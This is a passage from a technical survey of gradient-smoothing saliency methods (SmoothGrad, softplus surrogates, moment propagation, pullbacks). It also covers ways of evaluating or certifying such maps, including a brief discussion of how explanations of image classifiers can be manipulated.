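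$$\cos(\tilde G, G_\sigma) \approx \frac{\cos(\tilde G, \hat M)}{\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}}.$$

The correction works because the sampling error in $\hat M$ is independent of $\tilde G$ and, with many inputs, nearly orthogonal to it. Suppose $\rho = 0.01$ and we use 200 copies. The halves then have a similarity of about 0.50, so $\hat M$ has a similarity of 0.82 to the expected gradient. If $\tilde G$ and $\hat M$ have a similarity of 0.70, the corrected similarity for $\tilde G$ is 0.86.

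SmoothGrad needs about 270 copies to reach a similarity of 0.86 at this $\rho$, which takes as much compute as 550 to 820 predictions. If the mean-gate map uses ten forward passes to estimate its gates and then one gradient, it takes as much compute as 12 or 13 predictions, so it would be about 50 times faster at equal similarity. To reach 0.95, SmoothGrad needs about 920 copies, but the mean-gate map may not get there however many forward passes it uses. The measurement should cover several images, because the bias depends on the image and doesn't average out within a single map.

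## Other ways to smooth the gradient without many samples

SmoothDiff avoids most of the sampling by averaging a network's non-linearities separately. Three other methods smooth the saliency map of an existing network with little or no sampling. One replaces the ReLU with a smooth function, one carries the noise distribution through the network layer by layer, and one softens the gates only during backpropagation. Another approach changes the training so that the vanilla gradient is smoother.

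The two-unit networks from the previous section show how the first three methods differ from the expected gradient. Both use $x = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Method | Function whose gradient it returns | Cost | $\max(0, \max(0,x) - 0.5)$ | $\max(0, 0.5 - \max(0,x))$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected gradient | Smoothed model | Many samples in a deep network | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | Softplus network | One forward and one backward pass | 0.23 | −0.27 |
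| Propagated means and variances | Approximate mean output | About two of each | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Soft gates in the backward pass only | Usually none | One forward and one backward pass | 0.15 | −0.35 |

The ranking in two toy networks needn't carry over to real ones, but the causes of the errors do.

### Replacing the ReLU with softplus

As Smilkov and colleagues noted, the class score of a ReLU network generally isn't continuously differentiable. The most direct remedy is to replace every ReLU with a function that is, usually softplus:

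$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta a}\big).$$

The derivative of softplus, $1/(1 + e^{-\beta a})$, is a gate that opens gradually as the pre-activation $a$ increases, and the sharpness $\beta$ controls how quickly it opens. With $\beta = 1$, the gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $a$ goes from −2.2 to 2.2. With $\beta = 10$, it does so between −0.22 and 0.22. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU.

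Softplus is itself a ReLU averaged over noise. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this fact to connect softplus with SmoothGrad. They prove that for a single ReLU unit, the gradient after the replacement equals SmoothGrad with logistic noise and unlimited samples. The closest Gaussian, by their reckoning, has

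$$\sigma = \frac{\log 2\,\sqrt{2\pi}}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.74}{\beta}.$$

They call this a variance, but it is a standard deviation. The formula applies to noise in the pre-activation. Image noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$ when it reaches a unit with weight vector $w$, so the matching sharpness is $1.74/(\sigma\|w\|)$.

The unit with input weights 3 and 4 from the previous section needs $\beta = 1.74$ at $\sigma = 0.2$. With a pre-activation of 0.5, its softplus gate is then 0.70, close to the exact 0.69. At the same noise level, a unit whose weight vector has length 0.5 needs $\beta = 17$. A single $\beta$ for the whole network therefore corresponds to different noise levels for different units, even in the first layer. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes the result as covering networks with one hidden layer, but a single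 $\beta$ is correct for such a network only if all the weight vectors have the same length.

In deeper networks, replacing the ReLU with softplus also changes the forward pass. Softplus is larger than the ReLU everywhere, by $0.69/\beta$ at zero, so each layer passes inflated values to the next. Batch normalization doesn't correct this in evaluation mode, because it subtracts means stored from the ReLU network. The map is the exact gradient of the softplus network, which differs from both the original network and the smoothed model $f_\sigma$. In the first two-unit network, the second softplus gate is 0.46, although the real gate is open in only 31% of noisy copies. Multiplying it by the first gate, 0.5, ignores the dependence between the two gates. These two errors happen to partly cancel, so the result of 0.23 is closer to 0.31 than the mean-gate map's 0.15.

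The replacement takes a few lines in PyTorch:

```python
def soften(module, beta):
    for name, child in module.named_children():
        if isinstance(child, torch.nn.ReLU):
            setattr(module, name, torch.nn.Softplus(beta=beta))
        else:
            soften(child, beta)

smooth = copy.deepcopy(model).eval()
soften(smooth, beta=5.0)
```

This misses any ReLU that the model calls as a function instead of a module. It also leaves max pooling unchanged, so the gradient can still jump there. Comparing the class scores of `smooth` and `model` on the image before using the map shows whether their top classes match. If they differ, the map explains a decision that the original network didn't make.

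Dombrowski and colleagues studied attacks on explanations. They made barely visible changes to photographs so that VGG-16's saliency maps resembled those of unrelated photographs, while its output stayed almost constant. Recomputing the maps with a lower $\beta$ restored the original maps, and so did SmoothGrad with more noise. The two methods also resisted direct attacks about equally well, but softplus needed one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad. The researchers found that $\beta$ around 1 works well.

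Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that the direction of a softplus network's gradient changes by at most $\beta C$ per unit of distance along a surface of constant output, where $C$ depends on the weights. So there are good reasons to expect steadier maps from softplus. The evidence that these maps approximate the expected gradient in a deep network is much weaker. Dombrowski and colleagues stress that their theorem about this approximation covers only one layer, and for deeper networks they observe that the softplus and SmoothGrad maps look similar.

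### Measuring the gap to a smooth surrogate

How much does a smooth surrogate change the explanation? *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, presented at ICCV in 2025, proposes a measure. For a network $f$ and a surrogate $\tilde f$, the explanation gap is the squared distance between their gradients, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal G(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx.$$

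The surrogate is only implicit in many explanation methods, so the study uses a proxy for the gap. The proxy is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the vanilla gradient's map and that of the other method's map. A map's expected frequency is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power, so grainy maps score high.

The figures below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

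| Network | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Proxy for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same architecture with softplus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The researchers trained the softplus network in the second row with softplus from the start, rather than converting the ReLU network. Its vanilla gradient has a gap of zero by definition, because it is the gradient of the network being explained. The table therefore shows how training with smooth activations affects the gradient, not how far replacing ReLU with softplus would move an existing network's map. The network trained with softplus has a less grainy gradient, which SmoothGrad hardly changes. Across four datasets and ten random seeds, graininess rose with $\beta$.

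The proxy is a weak measure of faithfulness. Moving a pattern from the gazelle to the sky leaves its frequencies unchanged, so two maps can highlight entirely different pixels and still have a gap of zero. The study describes this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. The proxy is also unnecessary for SmoothGrad, because the surrogate's gradient is the expected gradient. Subtracting a converged SmoothGrad map from the vanilla gradient therefore gives the gap directly. For the single ReLU at $x = 0.1$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, the squared difference is $(1 - 0.69)^2 = 0.10$.

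Network depth had little effect on how quickly the power fell at high frequencies. This suggests that shattering doesn't fully explain grainy maps, though it doesn't contradict the shattering account, which concerns how gradients vary between inputs rather than between pixels. A comparison of vision transformers with ReLU and GELU activations also indicated that the small differences between methods on transformers are due more to the architecture than to the activation.

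### Carrying the noise through the network

Another option is to treat the noisy image as a probability distribution and calculate how each layer transforms it. The simplest version tracks only a mean and a variance for each unit and assumes the units are independent.

1. At the input, each value has mean $x_i$ and variance $\sigma^2$.
2. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns means $\mu_i$ and variances $v_i$ into means $\sum_i W_{ji}\mu_i + b_j$ and variances $\sum_i W_{ji}^2 v_i$.
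3. A ReLU whose pre-activation is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ has an output with mean $\mu\Phi(\mu/s) + s\varphi(\mu/s)$. The mean of its square is $(\mu^2 + s^2)\Phi(\mu/s) + \mu s\,\varphi(\mu/s)$, and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance.
4. The mean at the output approximates $f_\sigma(x)$. Differentiating it with respect to the $x_i$ gives an approximate expected gradient.

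Tracking variances requires a second pass through each linear layer, with squared weights, so the whole calculation takes roughly twice as much compute as one vanilla gradient.

In the first two-unit network, the second pre-activation again has mean −0.10 and standard deviation 0.58. Treating this as a normal distribution gives a mean output of 0.19, compared with an exact value of 0.20. To differentiate, suppose $x$ rises slightly. The mean of the second pre-activation then rises at a rate of 0.50 and its standard deviation at a rate of 0.34. The output responds to these with factors of 0.43 and 0.39, so

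$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.39 \times 0.34 = 0.35.$$

The mean-gate map has no counterpart to the second term. When $x$ rises, the noise passing the first gate becomes more variable, which also raises the average output. Including this effect recovers much of the dependence between layers that the mean-gate map omits. The result is also the gradient of an actual function, the propagated mean, although that function only approximates the smoothed model.

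Both assumptions fail in real networks. Neighbouring units share much of their noise. If a unit subtracts one of two identical activations from the other, their noise cancels, but the rule in step 2 assigns the unit twice the variance of either activation. Tracking covariances fixes this but is impractical for images. The first layer of VGG-16 has 3.2 million units, and their covariance matrix would take up about 41 TB in single precision.

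### Programs with branches

The same problem arises outside neural networks, in programs with if-statements. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, combine automatic differentiation with smooth interpretation, an existing technique that executes a program on normal distributions instead of numbers. At a branch, smooth interpretation follows both alternatives and weights them by their probabilities.

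Take a program that computes $y = 3x + 1$ and returns 1 if $y$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Ordinary automatic differentiation gives a derivative of 0 on either side of the jump. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ on the input, $y$ has a standard deviation of 1.5. At $x = 0$ its mean is 1, so the first branch has probability $\Phi(-0.67) = 0.25$, and this is also the average output. Differentiating the probability gives −0.64. (The paper's version of this example has the opposite sign, because it uses the probability that $y$ is positive.)

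The method rests on four approximations:

- The inputs to each operation are independent.
- Every result is normally distributed.
- A branch changes the weight of a distribution but doesn't cut off the values that the branch condition excludes.
- The program follows a limited number of paths and merges the rest.

Automatic differentiation can help estimate how much noise intermediate values share, using their derivatives with respect to the inputs. But Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger found that merging paths caused the largest errors. A tiny change in the input can change which paths the algorithm merges, so the derivative jumps and sometimes has the wrong sign.

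This is discouraging for deep networks, since every ReLU is a branch and VGG-16 has millions of them. Propagating one mean and variance per unit is an extreme form of merging that replaces the two branches with a single normal distribution after every ReLU. This avoids erratic choices about what to merge but gives a cruder description.

Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger also developed a sampling method that averages ordinary derivatives and adds a correction for the changing probability of each branch. The correction matters only where the output jumps. SmoothGrad doesn't need it because a ReLU network's score has no jumps. The sampling method was competitive on all four optimization problems, while the success of smooth interpretation depended on how complicated the branching was.

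### Beating Monte Carlo on wide random networks

The strongest evidence that calculation can outperform sampling comes from the Alignment Research Center. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a fully connected network with random weights over standard normal inputs. Their method propagates cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders are means and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution.

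They compared the method's mean squared error with that of Monte Carlo sampling on ReLU networks of width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations for both. The reference values came from about 17 billion samples per network.

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

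Quasi-random draws, by comparison, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. In theory, for a fixed depth, polynomial activations and a small enough target error, the best version of the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error with cumulants up to order $K$ is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $n$ the width, so the bound grows with depth and shrinks with width.

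A straightforward version that uses the same truncated series for a unit's variance as for the covariances has an error that doesn't shrink with width. The advantage in operation count doesn't yet make the method faster, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time in the current code.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. For probabilities this small, sampling does worse than guessing zero.

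These results concern the outputs of random networks, not the saliency maps of trained ones. The estimates are differentiable, so one could in principle centre the noise on an image, shrink it to $\sigma$ and differentiate the estimated class score. But a small error in the output doesn't guarantee a small error in the gradient. For example, an output error of $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.01 in size, but the resulting error in the derivative can reach 1.

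Training also removes the randomness the method depends on. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, and this did slightly worse than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They suspect that the estimates lose accuracy once training changes the weights, and list trained networks as an open problem. Size is also a problem for images, because tracking covariances takes on the order of $n^3$ operations per layer, or $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ for a layer as wide as a 224 × 224 colour image.

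### Softening gates only in the backward pass

The pullbacks of Satkiewicz and colleagues soften gates only in the backward pass, so they take about as much compute as a vanilla gradient and leave the class scores unchanged. They also avoid the inflated activations of a softplus network.

Satkiewicz and colleagues base pullbacks on the weights a network applies to a given image. If we ignore biases, a ReLU network's output for an image $x$ is $W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $W(x)$ depends on which gates are open. They treat the row of this matrix for the chosen class as the network's weight vector for that image. With hard gates, this row is the gradient, but with a smooth activation such as SiLU, it differs from the gradient because it leaves out the derivative of the gate.

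In a network with hard gates and no biases, multiplying each entry of the pullback by its input value and summing the results gives the class score. This no longer holds with soft gates. For example, a single ReLU with input 0.5 outputs 0.5, but with a soft gate of 0.69 the sum is 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.35.

Softened pullbacks are usually not the gradient of any function either. They can fail the same test as the mean-gate map, in which the score for $a$ must change with $b$ at the same rate as the score for $b$ changes with $a$. Networks with one hidden layer pass this test. Their softened pullback is the gradient of a network with a rounded ReLU. Two hidden layers are enough to fail it:

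1. Let $f(a, b) = \max(0, h)$ with $h = \max(0, a) + \max(0, b) - 1$, and use $\Phi$ as the soft gate everywhere.
2. The pullback's scores are $\Phi(h)\,\Phi(a)$ for $a$ and $\Phi(h)\,\Phi(b)$ for $b$.
3. At $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, we have $h = 0$. Changing $b$ slightly has no effect on $h$, because the forward pass uses the hard ReLU and its gate for $b$ is closed. The score for $a$ therefore doesn't change with $b$.
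4. Changing $a$ does change $h$, so the score for $b$ changes at a rate of $\varphi(0)\,\Phi(-1) = 0.06$.

The two rates differ because the gate for $b$ is closed in the forward pass but 16% open in the backward pass. In a softplus network, both passes use the same function, so the rates always agree. This mismatch matters when pullbacks replace gradients in Integrated Gradients. The scores from a true gradient add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, but pullbacks with this mismatch don't form a gradient field, so their total depends on the path between the two.

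A map can be useful without being a gradient, and the benchmark results in the previous section are favourable. Satkiewicz and colleagues also used pullbacks to change the image itself, taking a few steps along the pullback and recomputing it each time. A measure called infidelity was 2.8 to 5.5 times lower than after the same number of steps along the gradient. With "ostrich" as the target, necks and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. Such pictures show what the network associates with a class rather than what it relied on in the original photograph.

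### Training for smoother gradients

One can also train the network to have a smoother vanilla gradient, so that a single backward pass gives a readable map. The original SmoothGrad paper did this by adding noise to the training images, and the softplus networks above are another example. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* adds a penalty to the training loss, called Smooth Surface Regularization, that is proportional to the largest curvature of the loss around each training image. On CIFAR-10, this made maps harder to manipulate without a significant loss of accuracy. But for ReLU networks, the curvature formula includes only the conversion of class scores to probabilities, not the jumps at the gates, so the method doesn't directly penalize shattering in the class score.

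Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, and the network learns from the changed images. After the first part of the network, they add a block that blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The blur acts across neighbouring positions in one image, whereas SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

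The motivation for the approach is a bound for a model with a single smooth unit, in which the gradient changes more slowly if the activation has less curvature. The bound is uninformative for a ReLU, whose curvature is infinite at the kink, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. These used small convolutional networks and ResNets, with 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions of the network classified correctly.

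| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Output stability is the change in the vanilla gradient map divided by the change in the network's class scores, and lower is better. Adversarial training made it worse on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed part of this effect, but ordinary training still had the best value on each dataset. The measure may be somewhat unfair to adversarial training, which teaches the network to change its output less and so can raise the ratio even if the map changes no more than before.

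The order reversed for input stability. Bhusal and colleagues added noise that didn't change the prediction and measured the structural similarity between the maps before and after. Ordinary networks had the least stable maps. Adversarial training made maps more stable, and smoothing increased stability further, most clearly on ImageNette. Adversarial training also concentrated the scores on fewer pixels, and smoothing largely preserved that concentration. Mean and median filters gave broadly similar results, which suggests that local smoothing matters more than the Gaussian shape.

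In the user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated 60 vanilla gradient maps, made from 20 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with each of the three versions of the network. They didn't know which network a map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
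|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants clearly preferred smoother maps, although most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training alone. That trust may not have been warranted. On both datasets, participants gave the lowest trust ratings to the most accurate network, which was about ten percentage points more accurate than the others. They saw the maps but not the accuracy figures, so their ratings reflect how convincing the maps looked.

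As with training on noisy images, the map explains only the retrained network. It can't show why a tumour detector already in use flagged a slide, even if the retrained version flags the same one. Ye and Farnia's two ResNet50s differed only in their training photographs, yet their maps differed in most of their top pixels, and adversarial training changes a network far more deliberately. Adversarial training makes sense for someone who is still choosing which model to deploy and will accept the loss of accuracy, because the same model then produces the maps and makes the decisions.

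## Testing whether a smoothed map explains the model

A finished map can be close to the expected gradient without explaining the prediction. The half-average test can settle whether a SmoothGrad map is close, and more samples can bring it closer, but they don't help determine whether the expected gradient explains the prediction. Suppose an average over a million noisy copies of a photograph highlights the grass around a gazelle. We then know very precisely that the smoothed model responds to grass, but the network may still have recognized the clean photograph by the animal's horns.

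Researchers have no known correct saliency map for a deep network, so they test maps indirectly, by removing pixels or altering the network. These tests can give conflicting results for the same map, partly because they measure different things.

### Deleting pixels in order of score

The cheapest test removes the pixels that the map calls important and watches the prediction.

1. Sort the pixels of an image by score.
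2. Set the highest-scoring pixels to zero, a few at a time, and run the network after each step.
3. Plot the class probability against the share of deleted pixels and take the area under the curve. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a small area is better.

The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

In *SAM*, a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran both tests on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They compared SmoothGrad with three methods that cover or blur parts of the image and record the effect. The results for ResNet-50 are averages over the images and the settings they tried.

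| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sliding patch | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.21 | 0.62 |

SmoothGrad does about as well as the others on deletion and far worse on insertion. The texture of the maps probably explains much of this difference. The other three methods score whole patches, so their top-ranked pixels form a recognizable piece of the photograph when inserted. SmoothGrad scores single pixels, and its top few thousand may look like static on a black background even if every one matters.

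Deletion has the same weakness, because a photograph with many pixels removed is unlike anything the network saw in training. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

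### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute a map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each version and measure its accuracy on the matching test images. Repeat this five times.
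4. Compare the accuracy with what remains after removing random pixels, or pixels picked by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without looking at the network.

A good map should reduce accuracy more than the two controls do. The benchmark covered 18 ways of ranking pixels, five levels of removal and three datasets, and required 1,350 training runs.

In the 2018 results, the vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad did worse than a single unsmoothed map and took 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random removal on all three datasets.

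This result is weaker evidence against the expected gradient than it seems, because Hooker and colleagues averaged only 15 noisy copies. If the correlation between gradients at two copies is 0.01, an average over 15 has a similarity of only 0.36 to the expected gradient, so they may have tested mostly sampling error. The average of squared gradients settles with far fewer copies. The signs of the gradients may also have affected the result. If Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed averages, as their formulas suggest, SmoothGrad put pixels with strongly negative gradients last, while SmoothGrad-Squared put them near the top.

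Later papers sometimes use the name SmoothGrad-Squared for different methods. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average gradient, but cites Hooker and colleagues, who average the squared gradients. Squaring the average ranks pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value of ordinary SmoothGrad. We can therefore learn little from a benchmark score for SmoothGrad-Squared without knowing which formula was used.

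ROAR can also give an accurate map a poor score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map picks out the gazelle perfectly, removing those pixels leaves a grey gazelle-shaped hole, from which the retrained network can still recognize the animal. That map may then score worse than a less accurate one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information has a similar effect. If the original network relies on the horns alone, the retrained network can switch to the legs, so accuracy stays high even though the map correctly marked the horns.

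The most serious objection is that ROAR tests what information the data contain, which can differ from what the network uses. Hooker and colleagues' toy example illustrates this. They generated points with 16 features, of which only four depend on the label, while all 16 share a common source of noise. They then removed the 12 other features first, supposedly the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of plain deletion. With retraining, it held until the 12 were gone. But a least-squares model gives those 12 features nonzero weights, because they help it subtract the shared noise from the four useful ones. Plain deletion therefore correctly showed that the original model used the 12 features, and ROAR correctly showed that the task can be learned without them.

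### ROAD, without retraining

ROAD ("remove and debias") returns to testing the original network and tries to make the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the image looks slightly blurred instead of full of holes. For a good map, accuracy should fall sharply when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and stay intact for as long as possible when the least relevant are removed first.

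*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked eight methods with and without retraining, using this replacement both times. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. The paper concludes that retraining is unnecessary, which is a large practical gain because the test then needs only forward passes. However, the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct, since the two versions could share a bias.

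One such bias probably favours smooth maps. If a map's top pixels are scattered across the image, averaging their surviving neighbours restores them almost perfectly, so the prediction hardly changes. If the top pixels form a solid block, averaging from its edges can't restore the inside. A blurred map can therefore score better than a sharp one even when the sharp one is closer to what the network uses. A sensible control is to blur the vanilla gradient until it is about as coarse as the smoothed map and test it too.

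*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids removal by using a benchmark with a known answer, and includes SmoothGrad, VarGrad and their squared variants. Such a benchmark specifies which objects matter for the task, as Bykov and colleagues did with digits on unrelated backgrounds. This approach still requires assuming that the network solves the task as intended.

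### Randomizing the network's weights

A map can do well on removal tests just by outlining objects, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests for this problem.

1. Compute the map with the trained weights.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until the whole network is random.
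4. Compare each new map with the first one, for example by structural similarity or by the correlation between the two rankings of pixels.

If a map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Bansal and colleagues summarize findings that some methods behaved like edge detectors and gave similar maps despite random weights. SmoothGrad seems to have passed this test. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this as a reason for choosing it, relying on earlier work.

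A map of pure random noise would pass this test with the best possible score, because the map made after randomizing the weights would never resemble the one made before. Noise also inflates the score of SmoothGrad with few samples. The result should therefore be compared with the similarity between two runs on the trained network with different noise draws. If that similarity is 0.90 and falls to 0.10 with random weights, the map depends on the weights. If it was only 0.15 to begin with, a fall to 0.10 is almost no evidence that the map does.

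The display can also decide the outcome, because maps multiplied by the image share its edges whatever the weights are.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) describes a related test, which shifts the inputs without changing the model's outputs and checks whether the saliency map changes. For a linear score $wx + b$, the test adds a constant $m$ to every input and subtracts $wm$ from $b$ to compensate. The gradient is still $w$, but the gradient times the input changes from $wx$ to $w(x + m)$. SmoothGrad passes the test only when the method it averages does, so it passes with plain gradients but fails with gradients multiplied by the input, however many samples it uses.

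### How much the settings change the map

A map that depends heavily on arbitrary settings is hard to interpret even if it passes these tests. Bansal and colleagues measured sensitivity to the number of noisy copies by comparing SmoothGrad maps made from 50 copies with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800, at a noise level of 0.15. They used two ordinary ImageNet networks and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. The supplement to *SAM* lists the average structural similarity.

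| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

So 50 copies were enough for the adversarially trained networks but not for the ordinary ones, which most people use. In the photograph with the largest gap between the two versions of ResNet-50, the ordinary network's similarity was only 0.36. Bansal and colleagues note that these maps can look stable even when individual pixels change a lot.

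Test scores also varied. For a single photograph and the ordinary ResNet-50, the deletion score had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.045 across sample counts. Averages over a dataset hide this variation, so we can't use a small difference in average score to decide which method to trust on a particular image.

They also compared maps at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3 with a map at 0.2, and found large changes in the ordinary networks. They argue that the noise level should ideally make no difference to the map. That goes too far, because the maps of two different smoothed models can differ and both be correct. If a map changes with the sample count, though, at least one version of it is wrong. The experiment also doesn't separate these two effects. In the example they show, the ordinary ResNet-50's map got noisier as the noise level rose, as one would expect if more noise requires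 more samples than they used.

### Certified maps

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) presents a certificate for a modified SmoothGrad. The certificate is a proof that changing an image by less than a given amount cannot distort its map the way Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks did.

Their method marks the largest entries of each noisy copy's absolute gradient, say the top 10%, with a 1 and all others with a 0. The score of an entry is then the share $p$ of copies in which it makes the top 10%. If someone moves the image by a distance $R$, a share of $p$ can fall at most to

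$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the share of a competing entry can rise by the same amount on this scale. An entry therefore stays ahead of another if their values of $\Phi^{-1}$ differ by at least $2R/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $R = 0.03$, an entry with a share of 0.90 is certain to stay ahead of every entry below 0.81. Counting how many of the top entries have enough of a lead gives the guaranteed overlap between the map and any manipulated version.

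In practice we only have estimated shares, and the proof has to allow for an error in every one of them at once. For $d$ input values, $n$ copies and 95% confidence, the allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which for a 224 × 224 colour image is 0.395 with 50 copies. The entry with a share of 0.90 is then certain to beat nothing at all. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance to 0.031 and the threshold for this entry to 0.73. Even with that many, they got no useful guarantee for averages of ordinary absolute or squared gradients. Cutting every map down to zeros and ones made the difference.

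The guaranteed distance is small. The reported ImageNet results use $R = 0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker would reach that distance by changing one colour value of one pixel by about eight levels out of 256. Rounding an image to 256 levels moves it by about 0.44, about 15 times as far, though not in the worst direction.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the approach from the overlap of whole maps to single pixels. They also sparsify and smooth the maps, but they treat the result as a segmentation of the image and certify each pixel's importance separately. Their framework accepts any attribution method as a black box, and they tested 12 methods on five ImageNet models. Per-pixel certificates are more informative for a doctor who wants to know whether one spot on a scan would still be marked as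 important if the image changed slightly. If the attribution method is SmoothGrad, every smoothing sample needs a full SmoothGrad run.

A certificate concerns stability only. A map that marks the centre of every image, whatever the network does, can't be manipulated at all.

### How to fool a smoothed map

Smoothing makes attacks harder, as Dombrowski and colleagues found, but doesn't rule them out. The expected gradient can change no faster than $0.80\,g_{\max}/\sigma$, but at 15% noise this bound still allows a change of 5.3 times the longest gradient per unit of distance. If shattering has reduced the expected gradient to a tenth of that length, the bound allows it to change by its full length within a distance of 0.02. Real networks may be far steadier than this worst case. Code that reuses a fixed random seed helps attackers, because they can tune the image against those noise samples.

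Whoever builds the network has an easier way to deceive. SmoothGrad never differentiates the network at the clean image, only at noisy copies, and static is easy to detect. Suppose a network contains a detector $s(x)$ that is 1 for clean photographs and 0 for noisy ones, and computes

$$f(x) = s(x)\,h_1(x) + \big(1 - s(x)\big)\,h_2(x).$$

All real predictions come from $h_1$, which might rely on a hospital's watermark. The detector is 0 and flat at almost every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns the map of $h_2$, which might depend only on tissue. No number of samples would reveal that the predictions rely on the watermark, but the vanilla gradient would, and so would deleting the watermark from the clean image. A network that wasn't designed to mislead can have a similar problem if it treats noisy photographs differently from clean ones.

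### When the pattern moves

WassersteinGrad is based on a different objection, that averaging can be the wrong way to combine the maps. The study behind it, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, examines a network that forecasts the weather over France on a grid of about 2.5 km. The network predicts one hour at a time, using each forecast as input for the next. The study examines which parts of the high-altitude wind field influence the predicted rain in Paris.

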